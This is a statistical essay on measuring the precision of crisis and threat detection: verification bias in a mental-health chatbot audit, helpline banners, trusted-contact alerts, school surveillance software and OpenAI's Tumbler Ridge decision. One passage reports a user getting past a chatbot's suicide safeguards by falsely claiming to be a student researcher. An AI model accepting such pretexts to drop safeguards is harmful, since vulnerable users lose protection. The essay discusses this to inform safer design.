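In one example from the paper, a user had explained to Ash a private code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources.

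Clinicians confirmed 16% of the conversations they read in September and 51% in December. These percentages don't measure the judge's precision, because clinicians did not read the conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. In December, these made up 156 of the 224 conversations the judge flagged. The judge's precision that month was therefore between 16% (35 of 224), if none of the 156 were true cases, and 85% (191 of 224), if all of them were. The same calculation for September gives a range of 8% to 60%.

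Conversations that both programs flagged are probably true cases more often than those only the judge flagged, so the judge's precision in December was probably above 51%, though the batch doesn't show by how much. Results from September and December aren't comparable, because 318 of September's 576 flags came from only one or two runs and would not have counted in December.

### Verification bias

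Medical researchers have long had the same difficulty. A definitive check such as a biopsy is expensive or risky, so doctors mostly order it for patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes (1983, *Biometrics*) warned that leaving out the unchecked patients can seriously bias a test's measured sensitivity and specificity, a problem now called verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, the same two researchers reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

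Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented cancer scan given to 500 people:

| | Scanned | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Begg and Greenes's correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied people to everyone with the same scan result, which gives the last column. After this correction, the scan catches 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

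The scan's precision is 50 out of 75, or 67%, with or without the correction. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that precision stays the same only when the test result alone determines who gets checked. If other information also affects that choice, precision can be biased too. In the Ash batches, the safety classifier's decision determined which of the judge's flags the clinicians read, so the judge's precision could have been biased.

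Statisticians have extended the correction to cases where several tests determine who gets checked, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three tests. The extension doesn't work for the Ash batches because it requires some checked examples of each combination of results, and the clinicians checked only conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. Because the judge had flagged every conversation they checked, its sensitivity calculated from these batches would be 100%.

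### The random sample of 600

Slingshot's researchers avoided the problem by drawing another 600 conversations at random from the same 20,000. Clinicians labeled all of them without knowing what the judge had decided. With a threshold of three runs out of four, the results were:

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
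| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The judge flagged all six true cases and wrongly flagged five of the 594 others, for a specificity of 99.2%. Its precision was 6 out of 11, or 54.5%. This figure doesn't have to be adjusted for the base rate, because the prevalence is about 1% in both the sample and Ash's traffic.

But this precision is based on only eleven flags. The paper gives no confidence interval, but the standard exact method puts the precision between 23% and 83%, so the judge's flags could be mostly wrong or mostly right. If the clinicians had judged just one flagged conversation differently, the measured precision would have been 45% or 64%.

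The sample looks typical of the 20,000 conversations. The judge flagged 1.8% of the 600 sampled conversations, compared with 2.4% of the two full batches at the same threshold (258 conversations in September and 224 in December). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Precision would be much lower on a general chatbot's traffic. The judge's likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 0.84%, or about 119. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the odds that a flag is right would be 119 to 666, a precision of 15%. The paper's confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%, which would put precision between about 7% and 33%. In a million conversations, the judge would flag all 1,500 true cases and wrongly flag about 8,400 others.

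Precision could be higher than 15%, because a general chatbot probably has a smaller share of hard negatives than Ash, whose users talk about their mental health. But if the judge's true sensitivity were 54%, the lowest value in the paper's interval, precision would be 9%.

Also, the 54.5% describes the judge, not the classifier that intervenes in Ash's conversations. The clinicians' two batches included none of the 456 conversations that both programs had flagged, so they don't show how often the classifier is right.

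If 1% of the 20,000 conversations were true cases, there were about 200. Clinicians confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed, so it would have caught about 60%. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on the six cases in the random sample. But even if all 456 joint flags were right, the classifier caught at most 85% of the true cases that the judge flagged (456 of 536). The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, so the chatbot and classifier together did far better than the classifier alone.

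### How little six true cases can show

A sensitivity of 100% is not conclusive here, because a fairly poor detector could find six cases out of six. A detector that misses a fifth of all true cases would find all six about 26% of the time, since 0.8⁶ is 0.26. One that catches only 54% of true cases would find all six 2.5% of the time. That 2.5% chance sets the lower limit of the paper's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 54% to 100%.

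A shortcut called the rule of three handles results of this kind when the sample is larger. Suppose something has happened zero times in $n$ independent trials. The highest rate $r$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which zero events would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly −3. When $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, so

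$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

None of the 600 conversations was a true case in which the user got no crisis resources. By the rule of three, the rate of such failures is at most 3 ÷ 600, or 0.50%, with 95% confidence. The paper presents this as an upper bound for the whole population of conversations. This is correct but only weakly reassuring, because only about 1% of conversations were true cases. A chatbot that offered crisis resources in half of those cases would fail in about 0.5% of all conversations, right at the bound, and one that never offered any would fail in about 1%.

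The paper also applies the rule to the 318 September conversations that the judge flagged in only one or two runs. None of them was a failure, so the upper bound on this group's failure rate is 3 ÷ 318, or 0.94%. This result helps justify the stricter threshold in December, but it isn't evidence that the group contained no true cases. The chatbot may have handled some true cases well, and a threshold of three runs would still have missed them.

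The judge could have missed many cases even though clinicians found none in their sample. It left about 19,500 of the 20,000 conversations unflagged at the three-run threshold, and clinicians read 589 of these. By the rule of three, finding no true cases in 589 conversations gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.51% on the rate of true cases, or about 100 missed cases among all the unflagged conversations.

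Finding one more true case among the 589 would have lowered the judge's sensitivity to 86%. Cronin and Vickers describe a more extreme example, in which a study of a cervical cancer test reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias. The researchers had given the definitive examination to 122 of the 435 participants and found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

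To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 5% of true cases, the judge would have to catch all of about 60 true cases. Clinicians would need to read around 6,000 random conversations to find 60 true cases at Ash's prevalence, and 40,000 at a prevalence of 0.15%.

### Three failures out of how many?

In three of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot offered no crisis resources in that conversation. All three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote "SH" at the end of the conversation, which might have meant self-harm. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number until two conversations later. In the third, it talked the user out of self-harm. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and left a grateful comment afterwards.

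An earlier version of the paper described these as "edge cases" rather than true false negatives. The current version counts them as failures in all its figures, which is the better choice, because researchers who excuse failures after reading the details can excuse nearly all of them. But the paper's headline failure rate, 0.38%, is 3 divided by 800, the number of conversations that the judge flagged across the two batches. Other denominators give very different rates:

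| Three failures divided by | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% | Known failures among all conversations |
| 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% | Known failures among the judge's flags, with a different threshold each month |
| 482 conversations flagged in at least three runs | 0.62% | The same, with one threshold for both months |
| About 200 estimated true cases | 1.5% | Known failures among conversations where someone was at risk |
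| 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3.8% | The chatbot's failures when the classifier had not reacted |

All of these are correct, but the 0.38% is hard to interpret. At least 264 of the 800 flagged conversations were false positives, since clinicians read them and found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Every false positive adds to the denominator, so a less precise judge makes the chatbot look safer. The 318 flags from one or two runs in September added no failures and lowered the rate from 0.62% to 0.38%. A judge that flagged every conversation would have lowered it to 0.015%, even if the chatbot had treated its users exactly the same way.

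*Chatbot Safety*, by the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, shows how easily readers can misunderstand the figure. Insel, who led the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, wrote that the judge had flagged 800 conversations "as high risk" and that the safeguards had missed 3 of them. A reader would naturally conclude that the safeguards failed in 0.38% of high-risk conversations. Insel found the results reassuring but warned that they were a lower bound because the judge might have missed some cases.

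The number of true cases is the most useful denominator for deciding whether Ash is safe. The 1.5% is a rough estimate, because the random sample is compatible with anywhere from about 75 to 430 true cases among the 20,000 conversations. The 3.8% has a more certain denominator but covers only the cases that the classifier missed. It is also based on only three failures, so its confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 10.6%. December's zero failures aren't good evidence of improvement, because if the failure rate was the same in both months, all three failures would fall among September's 45 cases about 17% of the time.

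The paper tries to account for failures that the judge missed. It divides the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, which gives 3 if the sensitivity is 100% and about 5.5 if it is 54%. This assumes that the judge catches the chatbot's failures as often as it catches other true cases. But in all six cases used to measure its sensitivity, the chatbot had offered crisis resources. The judge is also a language model, so it may well miss the same hints that the chatbot missed. The real number of failures could therefore be higher than 5.5.

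### Low precision in a filter for clinicians

*Beyond Simulations* calls the judge's precision "moderate" and defends this as deliberate. The judge selects conversations for clinicians to read, so its designers preferred extra false positives to missed cases.

The judge's flags are useful in an audit because they reduce how much clinicians have to read to find true cases. In the random sample, clinicians had to read 100 conversations for each true case. If they had read only the conversations the judge flagged, they would have read fewer than two. At a prevalence of 0.15%, they would read about seven flagged conversations per true case instead of 667 random ones. A wrong flag takes up some of a clinician's time, and the user never learns of it.

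Reading time can still become a serious limit. With the September threshold, the clinicians had to read 276 conversations, 231 of them false positives. The stricter December threshold cut this by three-quarters, to 68. Even with that threshold, at a prevalence of 0.15%, the judge would produce about 8,400 false positives per million conversations. If a clinician spent five minutes on each, reviewing them would take 700 hours.

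The judge's instructions also fit poorly with the claim that it favours finding every case. They describe false positives as "deeply harmful" because a wrong flag distresses users and damages their trust. The judge must not flag "I hate living" when the user is upset about a situation and expresses no wish to die, and it must give great weight to a user's assurance that they won't act on their thoughts. These rules are sensible for a program that interrupts a conversation, but in an audit a flag only sends the conversation to a clinician, so the judge could be more sensitive without upsetting users.

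The defence does not cover the safety classifier, whose flags can change what the user sees. The earlier version of the paper said that future studies should measure false positives, but suggested that they do less harm in AI systems than in clinical care, where they can lead to unnecessary hospital stays. This suggestion is plausible for a flag that only shows the user a crisis line number.

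## Crisis banners, school alerts and the cost of a false positive

The precision a classifier needs depends on what happens to the people it flags. Someone who sees an unnecessary helpline number in a chatbot can ignore it. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old spent a night in jail after school software flagged an offensive joke. A precision of 3% may be good enough for showing a phone number, while even 80% would be too low for an arrest.

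### When acting on a flag pays

Suppose a company acts on 100 flags and 3 of them are right. Three people get whatever benefit the response brings, and 97 suffer whatever harm it does to someone who didn't need it. Write $B$ for the benefit of acting on a true case and $C$ for the harm of acting on a false positive, both compared with doing nothing. Acting pays if $3B$ is greater than $97C$. For any precision, the condition is

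$$\text{precision} \times B > (1-\text{precision}) \times C$$

and solving for precision gives

$$\text{precision} > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

If a banner helps someone at risk 50 times as much as it harms someone who isn't, the classifier needs a precision of at least 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, for its banners to do at least as much good as harm. If the benefit and the harm are equal, it needs at least 50%.

In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. They call the ratio of harm to benefit "typically subjective" and expect it to vary between clinicians and between patients.

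The last column of the next table gives the highest false positive rate that a classifier with 95% sensitivity could have at a prevalence of 0.15%.

| Benefit compared with harm | Minimum precision | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% | no limit |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.14% |
| One-tenth | 91% | 0.014% |

The classifier in the opening example, with a false positive rate of 5%, is good enough for only the first two rows. In the first row, even showing a banner in every conversation would be better than never showing one.

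The rule also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A company that acts on flags with a precision of 2.8% is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that a necessary intervention does at least 35 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. Carter and Spittal's rule of thumb for psychiatric patients, a precision above 80%, implies that an unnecessary intervention does four times as much harm as a necessary one does good. That is plausible for detention but not for a phone call, and they accept a lower precision for cheap, harmless help.

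A company that can move its threshold should apply the rule to its least certain flags, not to the average. Suppose 1,000 flags include 30 true cases, 28 of them among the 500 flags with the highest scores. If the benefit of acting on a true case is 50 times the harm of acting on a false one, acting on all 1,000 flags does more good than harm, because the average precision is 3%. But the 500 lower-scoring flags have a precision of only 0.4%, and ignoring them would increase the net benefit by 75%.

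*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) argues against critics who dismiss suicide prediction because its precision is low. Fazel helped develop one of the prediction tools the paper defends. The paper cites an analysis of American primary care in which safety planning and phone calls were cost-effective if the model that selected patients had a precision of at least 0.8% for suicide attempts. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the minimum was 1.7%. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* rounds the second figure to 2% and notes that doctors use similar thresholds for preventing other rare but serious outcomes.

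These minimums are far below the precision that most critics of suicide prediction ask for, but I see no good reason to reject them for their original purpose.

 But they apply to phone calls and therapy, and a response that can hurt the person flagged needs a higher precision.

### The banner on Claude.ai

Anthropic's banner is among the mildest responses to a flag. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic says a small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai, the website for its chatbot Claude, for moments when crisis resources might help. When it finds one, a banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline or other resources in the user's country. The helplines come from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries.

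Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude. Dismissing it doesn't affect their account, and it won't reappear for about two hours. Users can also follow a link to Koko, a nonprofit whose free tool helps them write a safety plan in about five minutes. Anthropic doesn't send their conversations to Koko or the helplines.

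The company says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. This is a reasonable judgement about $B$ and $C$. A novelist who spent eight hours on a suicide scene would see the banner about four times and could close it in a second each time.

Anthropic, though, designed its classifier to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so showing the novelist a banner is correct under its policy. The company's protocol for such conversations also covers users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. A flag can therefore follow the policy even when the user isn't at risk.

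The difference can be very large. Suppose that, in a million conversations, 1,500 users are at risk and another 10,000 are writing fiction about suicide or trying to help someone else. The classifier flags 95% of both groups and 0.1% of everyone else:

| | User at risk | Fiction, or help for someone else | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,500 | 10,000 | 988,500 | 1,000,000 |
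| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,500 | 989 | 11,914 |

Precision is 92% when measured against the policy, but 12% when measured against whether the user is at risk. A company could truthfully advertise the 92% while seven out of eight banners went to people who were in no danger. Even 12% precision would justify showing a banner if its benefit to a user at risk were more than about seven times its harm to a user who wasn't, but it would be far too low to justify calling someone's family.

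The broader definition makes sense because people at risk sometimes present their questions as fiction or research. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, mentions the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got around a chatbot's safeguards during a suicidal period by claiming to be a student doing research. A classifier that ignored such conversations would produce fewer false positives but miss people in Ellenhorn's position.

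Anthropic has not published the classifier's sensitivity, false positive rate or precision under either definition. In its protocol, Anthropic says only that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, and on another help page it concedes that its safety features can produce false positives and false negatives. The December post does give scores for Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, responded appropriately to 98.6% of test messages that showed a clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics. Like OpenAI's scores, these don't measure detection, so the 0.075% isn't the banner's false positive rate.

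Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude from the outside and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis or self-harm. This is some evidence of sensitivity to clear signs, but it doesn't show how often people who aren't in crisis see the banner.

A banner's benefit is probably modest too. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call a crisis line is not a safety plan, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. $B$ is an average over everyone at risk who sees the banner, so if one in 100 of them gets real help as a result, $B$ is a hundredth of the value of that help. This could still be many times the harm of an unwanted banner.

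Stopping the conversation is a harsher response than showing a banner. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, as of February 2026, Google's Gemini chatbot redirected users to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation when a prompt was highly likely to concern self-harm. The novelist then gets no answer, and someone in crisis may feel abandoned. Stopping therefore has a higher $C$ and a lower $B$ than a banner, so it needs higher precision.

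### Trusted contacts and safety summaries

OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature can notify another person, so a mistake can frighten a friend or reveal something private. Several parts of its design reduce this harm. According to OpenAI, an adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then aim to assess the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

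The review also raises precision. Suppose the automated flags have a precision of 3%, and the reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. Out of 100 flags, they would confirm 2.7 true cases and 4.85 false ones on average, a precision of 36%. Notifying the contact would then be worthwhile if the benefit in a true case was about twice the harm in a false one. Without the review, the benefit would have to be 32 times the harm.

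Doctors have a similar middle option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a doctor who can order another test before deciding on treatment. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should do nothing, and above the higher one, treat at once. Further testing is worthwhile only between them, and that range narrows as the test becomes more harmful or expensive. For chatbots, the test is a stranger reading a private conversation, and the user loses privacy even when the reviewer correctly decides to do nothing.

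OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. Lower thresholds usually produce more false positives, which are easier to accept when they lead to a blocked reply than to a police visit.

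Safety summaries, the notes that carry context from one conversation to another, can make a mistake last longer. OpenAI reports that in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations designed to be difficult, the summaries improved safe responses across conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These gains are substantial, but if ChatGPT wrote a mistaken note about a crime novelist, it might later refuse to give ordinary details about medicines, and the novelist might not guess why.

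The notes' factuality scores averaged 4.34, which could mean that nearly all of them contain small errors, or that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. Their time limit reduces the harm a bad note can do.

### Software that monitors students' accounts

American schools use similar classifiers, but school staff choose the response, which can be much harsher. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle's software to monitor some 6 million students. The software scans what students write and search for on school devices and accounts, at any hour. When it detects a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's human reviewers, who alert the school if they think it might be serious.

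The best published count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press article, analyses records of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the district in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. The alerts therefore had a precision of a little over one-third, even after Gaggle's reviewers removed the flags they considered harmless.

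A precision of one-third is about twelve times that of the classifier in the opening example, and it would be excellent for a helpline banner. At that precision, an alert is worth acting on if the benefit of responding to a true alert is at least about twice the harm of responding to a false one. A quiet conversation with a counsellor probably meets this condition, but more serious responses may not.

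The share of alerts that are false also depends on what counts as a true case. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they meant 50, and all 50 fell within the ten months, about 4% of the alerts concerned an imminent threat. The other genuine alerts presumably concerned less urgent problems, which may deserve a counsellor's attention but not an emergency response.

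Some of the mistakes in Lawrence were minor. Gaggle flagged Natasha Torkzaban, then a student there, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also wrongly flagged photography students' pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. The school called the students to the principal's office, where some had backup copies that proved the flags wrong. The district later changed its settings to reduce false alerts.

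In Vancouver, Washington, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students within a year, about 10% of the district. At the city's School of Arts and Academics, they flagged about one in four. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may be more distressed than others, but they probably also write more fiction, which makes their writing harder to classify correctly.

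An alert can do harm even when its subject really is distressed. Bryan and Lurye found that screenshots from Vancouver had potentially revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. The district also accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff found Gaggle helpful, but the school board dropped it in 2023 after complaints, including one that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

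The Tennessee student joked about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let them speak to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school. The software correctly detected threatening words, so the alert was a false positive only if the software was meant to find students who intended violence. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

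In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on psychiatric evaluation, or about one alert in seven. Lurye doesn't report how many of these children were in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told her that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and unhelpful. If a response does more harm than good even to children who are at risk, $B$ is negative, and even perfect precision would not justify the response.

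School staff also describe cases in which alerts helped. A counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that an alert makes it possible to get help. In a district near Seattle, a student who may have been a trafficking victim used the monitoring to reach staff, knowing that someone would read the messages. School staff and health care providers told RAND, an American research institute, in interviews about real cases in which the software had identified a student at risk, according to K-12 Dive.

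In *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, an essay for TIME, the RAND researchers Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) write that no study had checked which flagged students were really at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. They also report that one school suspended a student with mental health problems after an alert, and that many schools send suicide alerts straight to the police at weekends and on holidays. Because the same alert can lead to a counsellor on a weekday and the police at a weekend, a district would need a different minimum precision for each response.

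Parents who get alerts directly seem more positive about them, though the evidence is weak. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. About 32% said they had first learned of a possible risk from the alert, and 72% said it had brought them closer to their child. But the researchers excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, which removed many of the likely false positives, and they didn't ask the children.

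Alongside, a wellness chatbot for students, checks with the student before it alerts the school. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* explains that when the software detects a possible risk, the bot says it is concerned and asks, "did I get that right?" If the student says yes and confirms a serious problem, the bot asks about its severity, gives a hotline number, helps with a safety plan and notifies staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This check takes little effort and can prevent many false alarms, but a frightened student may say no, and the clinician's review could come too late.

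### Who decides what a false positive costs

The people who choose the threshold are rarely harmed by false positives. A chatbot company may face a lawsuit when it misses someone who dies, but it will hardly ever hear from a user who closed an unnecessary banner. Schools have a similar incentive. Patterson told Bryan and Lurye that a school will be held liable if a student makes a threat on its computers. Tennessee's legislature requires schools to report every threat of mass violence to the police, however unlikely it seems.

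Students might weigh the benefits and harms of monitoring differently from adults. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites research finding that most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring for risks of harm, while students had mixed views. The Knight Institute recounts that student journalists in Lawrence persuaded the district to exempt their files because monitoring could discourage critical reporting about the schools. Current and former students later sued. The district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle, but Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that it had switched to a similar product.

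A chatbot company can let adults make some of these decisions themselves. Trusted Contact does this well, since users who would hate a mistaken message to a friend can leave it off. But some of the people who most need help will never turn it on.

### Alarm fatigue and users who stop confiding

The rule treats $B$ as fixed, but the benefit of an alert depends on whether anyone responds to it properly. Suppose a school receives 100 alerts, 3 of them true, and its counsellor has time to follow up 20. If the counsellor can't tell which alerts are true, an average of 0.6 at-risk students will get help. Boudreaux, of RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without enough counsellors. Vancouver's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three years, about as much as one extra counsellor.

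Staff who see too many false alarms may also stop taking alerts seriously (alarm fatigue). Making alerts harder to ignore helps at first. AJMC's *AI-powered clinical alerts show promise in suicide risk prevention* describes a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Doctors there assessed the suicide risk of 42% of flagged patients when the alert interrupted their work, but only 4% when it didn't. But each interruption takes time from other patients, so it raises $C$ as well as $B$. Doctors might also start dismissing these alerts if most of them were wrong.

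Monitoring can also affect people whom the classifier never flags. When a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The rule leaves out this cost because it counts only flagged people. Adding a small harm $D$ for each of the $N$ conversations that a company screens gives

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{true flags} \times B - \text{false flags} \times C - N \times D$$

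In the opening example, a million conversations produce 1,425 true flags and 49,925 false ones. If $B$ is 50 times $C$, acting on the flags has a net benefit of $21{,}325C$ before the last term, or about $0.02C$ per conversation. So the system does more harm than good if being monitored harms the average user more than about a fiftieth as much as an unnecessary banner does. This seems unlikely for a banner that users can dismiss, but quite possible for software that might report a teenager to the principal.

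The people who stop confiding may include those the system is meant to detect. The counsellor in Vancouver said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents, and fear of hospitalisation was one of the barriers. If a fifth of at-risk users stop confiding in the chatbot, a classifier with 95% sensitivity will detect only 76% of all at-risk users. Its measured sensitivity will still be 95%, because reviewers can check only what users wrote.

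## Threats of violence and referral to the police

Reporting a user to the police is one of the harshest actions a chatbot company can take against them. Planned attacks are also far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so with the same error rates, a classifier that looks for them will have a larger share of false positives among its flags. In the best-documented case, OpenAI considered reporting a user and decided not to.

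### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, because OpenAI reported users only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company banned her account instead.

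According to the police, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother on February 10, 2026, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI. O'Leary explained that human reviewers had assessed the account in June and had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account to the police. O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to several months earlier, so it seems to have begun before the shooting.

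The classifier worked as intended in June 2025. It flagged the account, and people read the conversations. A lower threshold would not have changed what happened next, because the reviewers and leaders chose not to refer the account to the police. However, OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds for detecting violent activities.

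More flexible criteria will also catch more innocent users. Reviewers can assess a named victim, weapon and date, but a user who only writes about violence at length could be planning an attack, writing a thriller or venting during a bad week. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families. The company has not published the numbers needed to estimate how many people would suffer that distress.

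### Eighty attackers among 800 million users

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a given week 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or one in 10 million, are planning an attack. A classifier flags 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users (a specificity of 99.99%). Human reviewers then read everything it flags, keeping 90% of the true cases and dismissing 99% of the false positives.

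| | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 80 | 799,999,920 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 72 | about 80,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | about 65 | about 800 | 7.5% |

These error rates are all optimistic. The classifier's false positive rate is 500 times lower than in the opening example, and reviewers who correctly dismiss 99 out of 100 false alarms are doing very well. Even so, the company would report about 12 innocent people for every person planning an attack.

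In the odds form, each stage multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. The classifier's is 90% ÷ 0.01%, or 9,000, and the reviewers' is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 9{,}000 \times 90 \approx \frac{1}{12}$$

For half of the reports to be right, the two ratios would have to multiply to 10 million. They multiply to 810,000.

Adding another stage would help. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one in which the company investigates in more depth when reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm. The investigators use structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Suppose the investigators keep 90% of the true cases and dismiss 95% of the rest. The company would then report about 58 people who were planning an attack and 40 who weren't, a precision of 59%.

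But every stage also loses some true cases. The classifier alone misses 8 of the 80 attackers, and the total rises to 15 after the reviewers and 22 after the investigators. Van Rootselaar's account, for example, was lost at a later stage, after the classifier had found it.

The number of attackers is the least certain figure in the example, and precision after human review depends heavily on it. Precision would be 0.8% with 8 attackers and 45% with 800. OpenAI probably doesn't know which number is closer to the truth, because to find out it would have to identify the attackers its system misses.

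If reading each of the 80,000 flags takes ten minutes, the company would also need more than 330 full-time reviewers for violence alone. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small trained team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to intend to harm others, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Such a team has to either raise the classifier's threshold and miss more attackers, or read faster and probably make more mistakes.

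### When the same words mislead both stages

The calculation assumes that reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms that reach them. Reviewers could easily dismiss 99% of ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes or taxes, but the classifier has already filtered these out. The false alarms are harder to dismiss because they come from the 80,000 harmless users whose writing looks most like a plan for violence.

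Precisely, the reviewers' likelihood ratio has to be measured among flagged users:

$$\frac{P(\text{passed on} \mid \text{flagged, attacker})}{P(\text{passed on} \mid \text{flagged, not an attacker})}$$

If the program and the human reviewer erred independently, this ratio would equal the ratio among all users. It will usually be lower, because a furious rant about an ex-husband can mislead a person for the same reason it misled the program.

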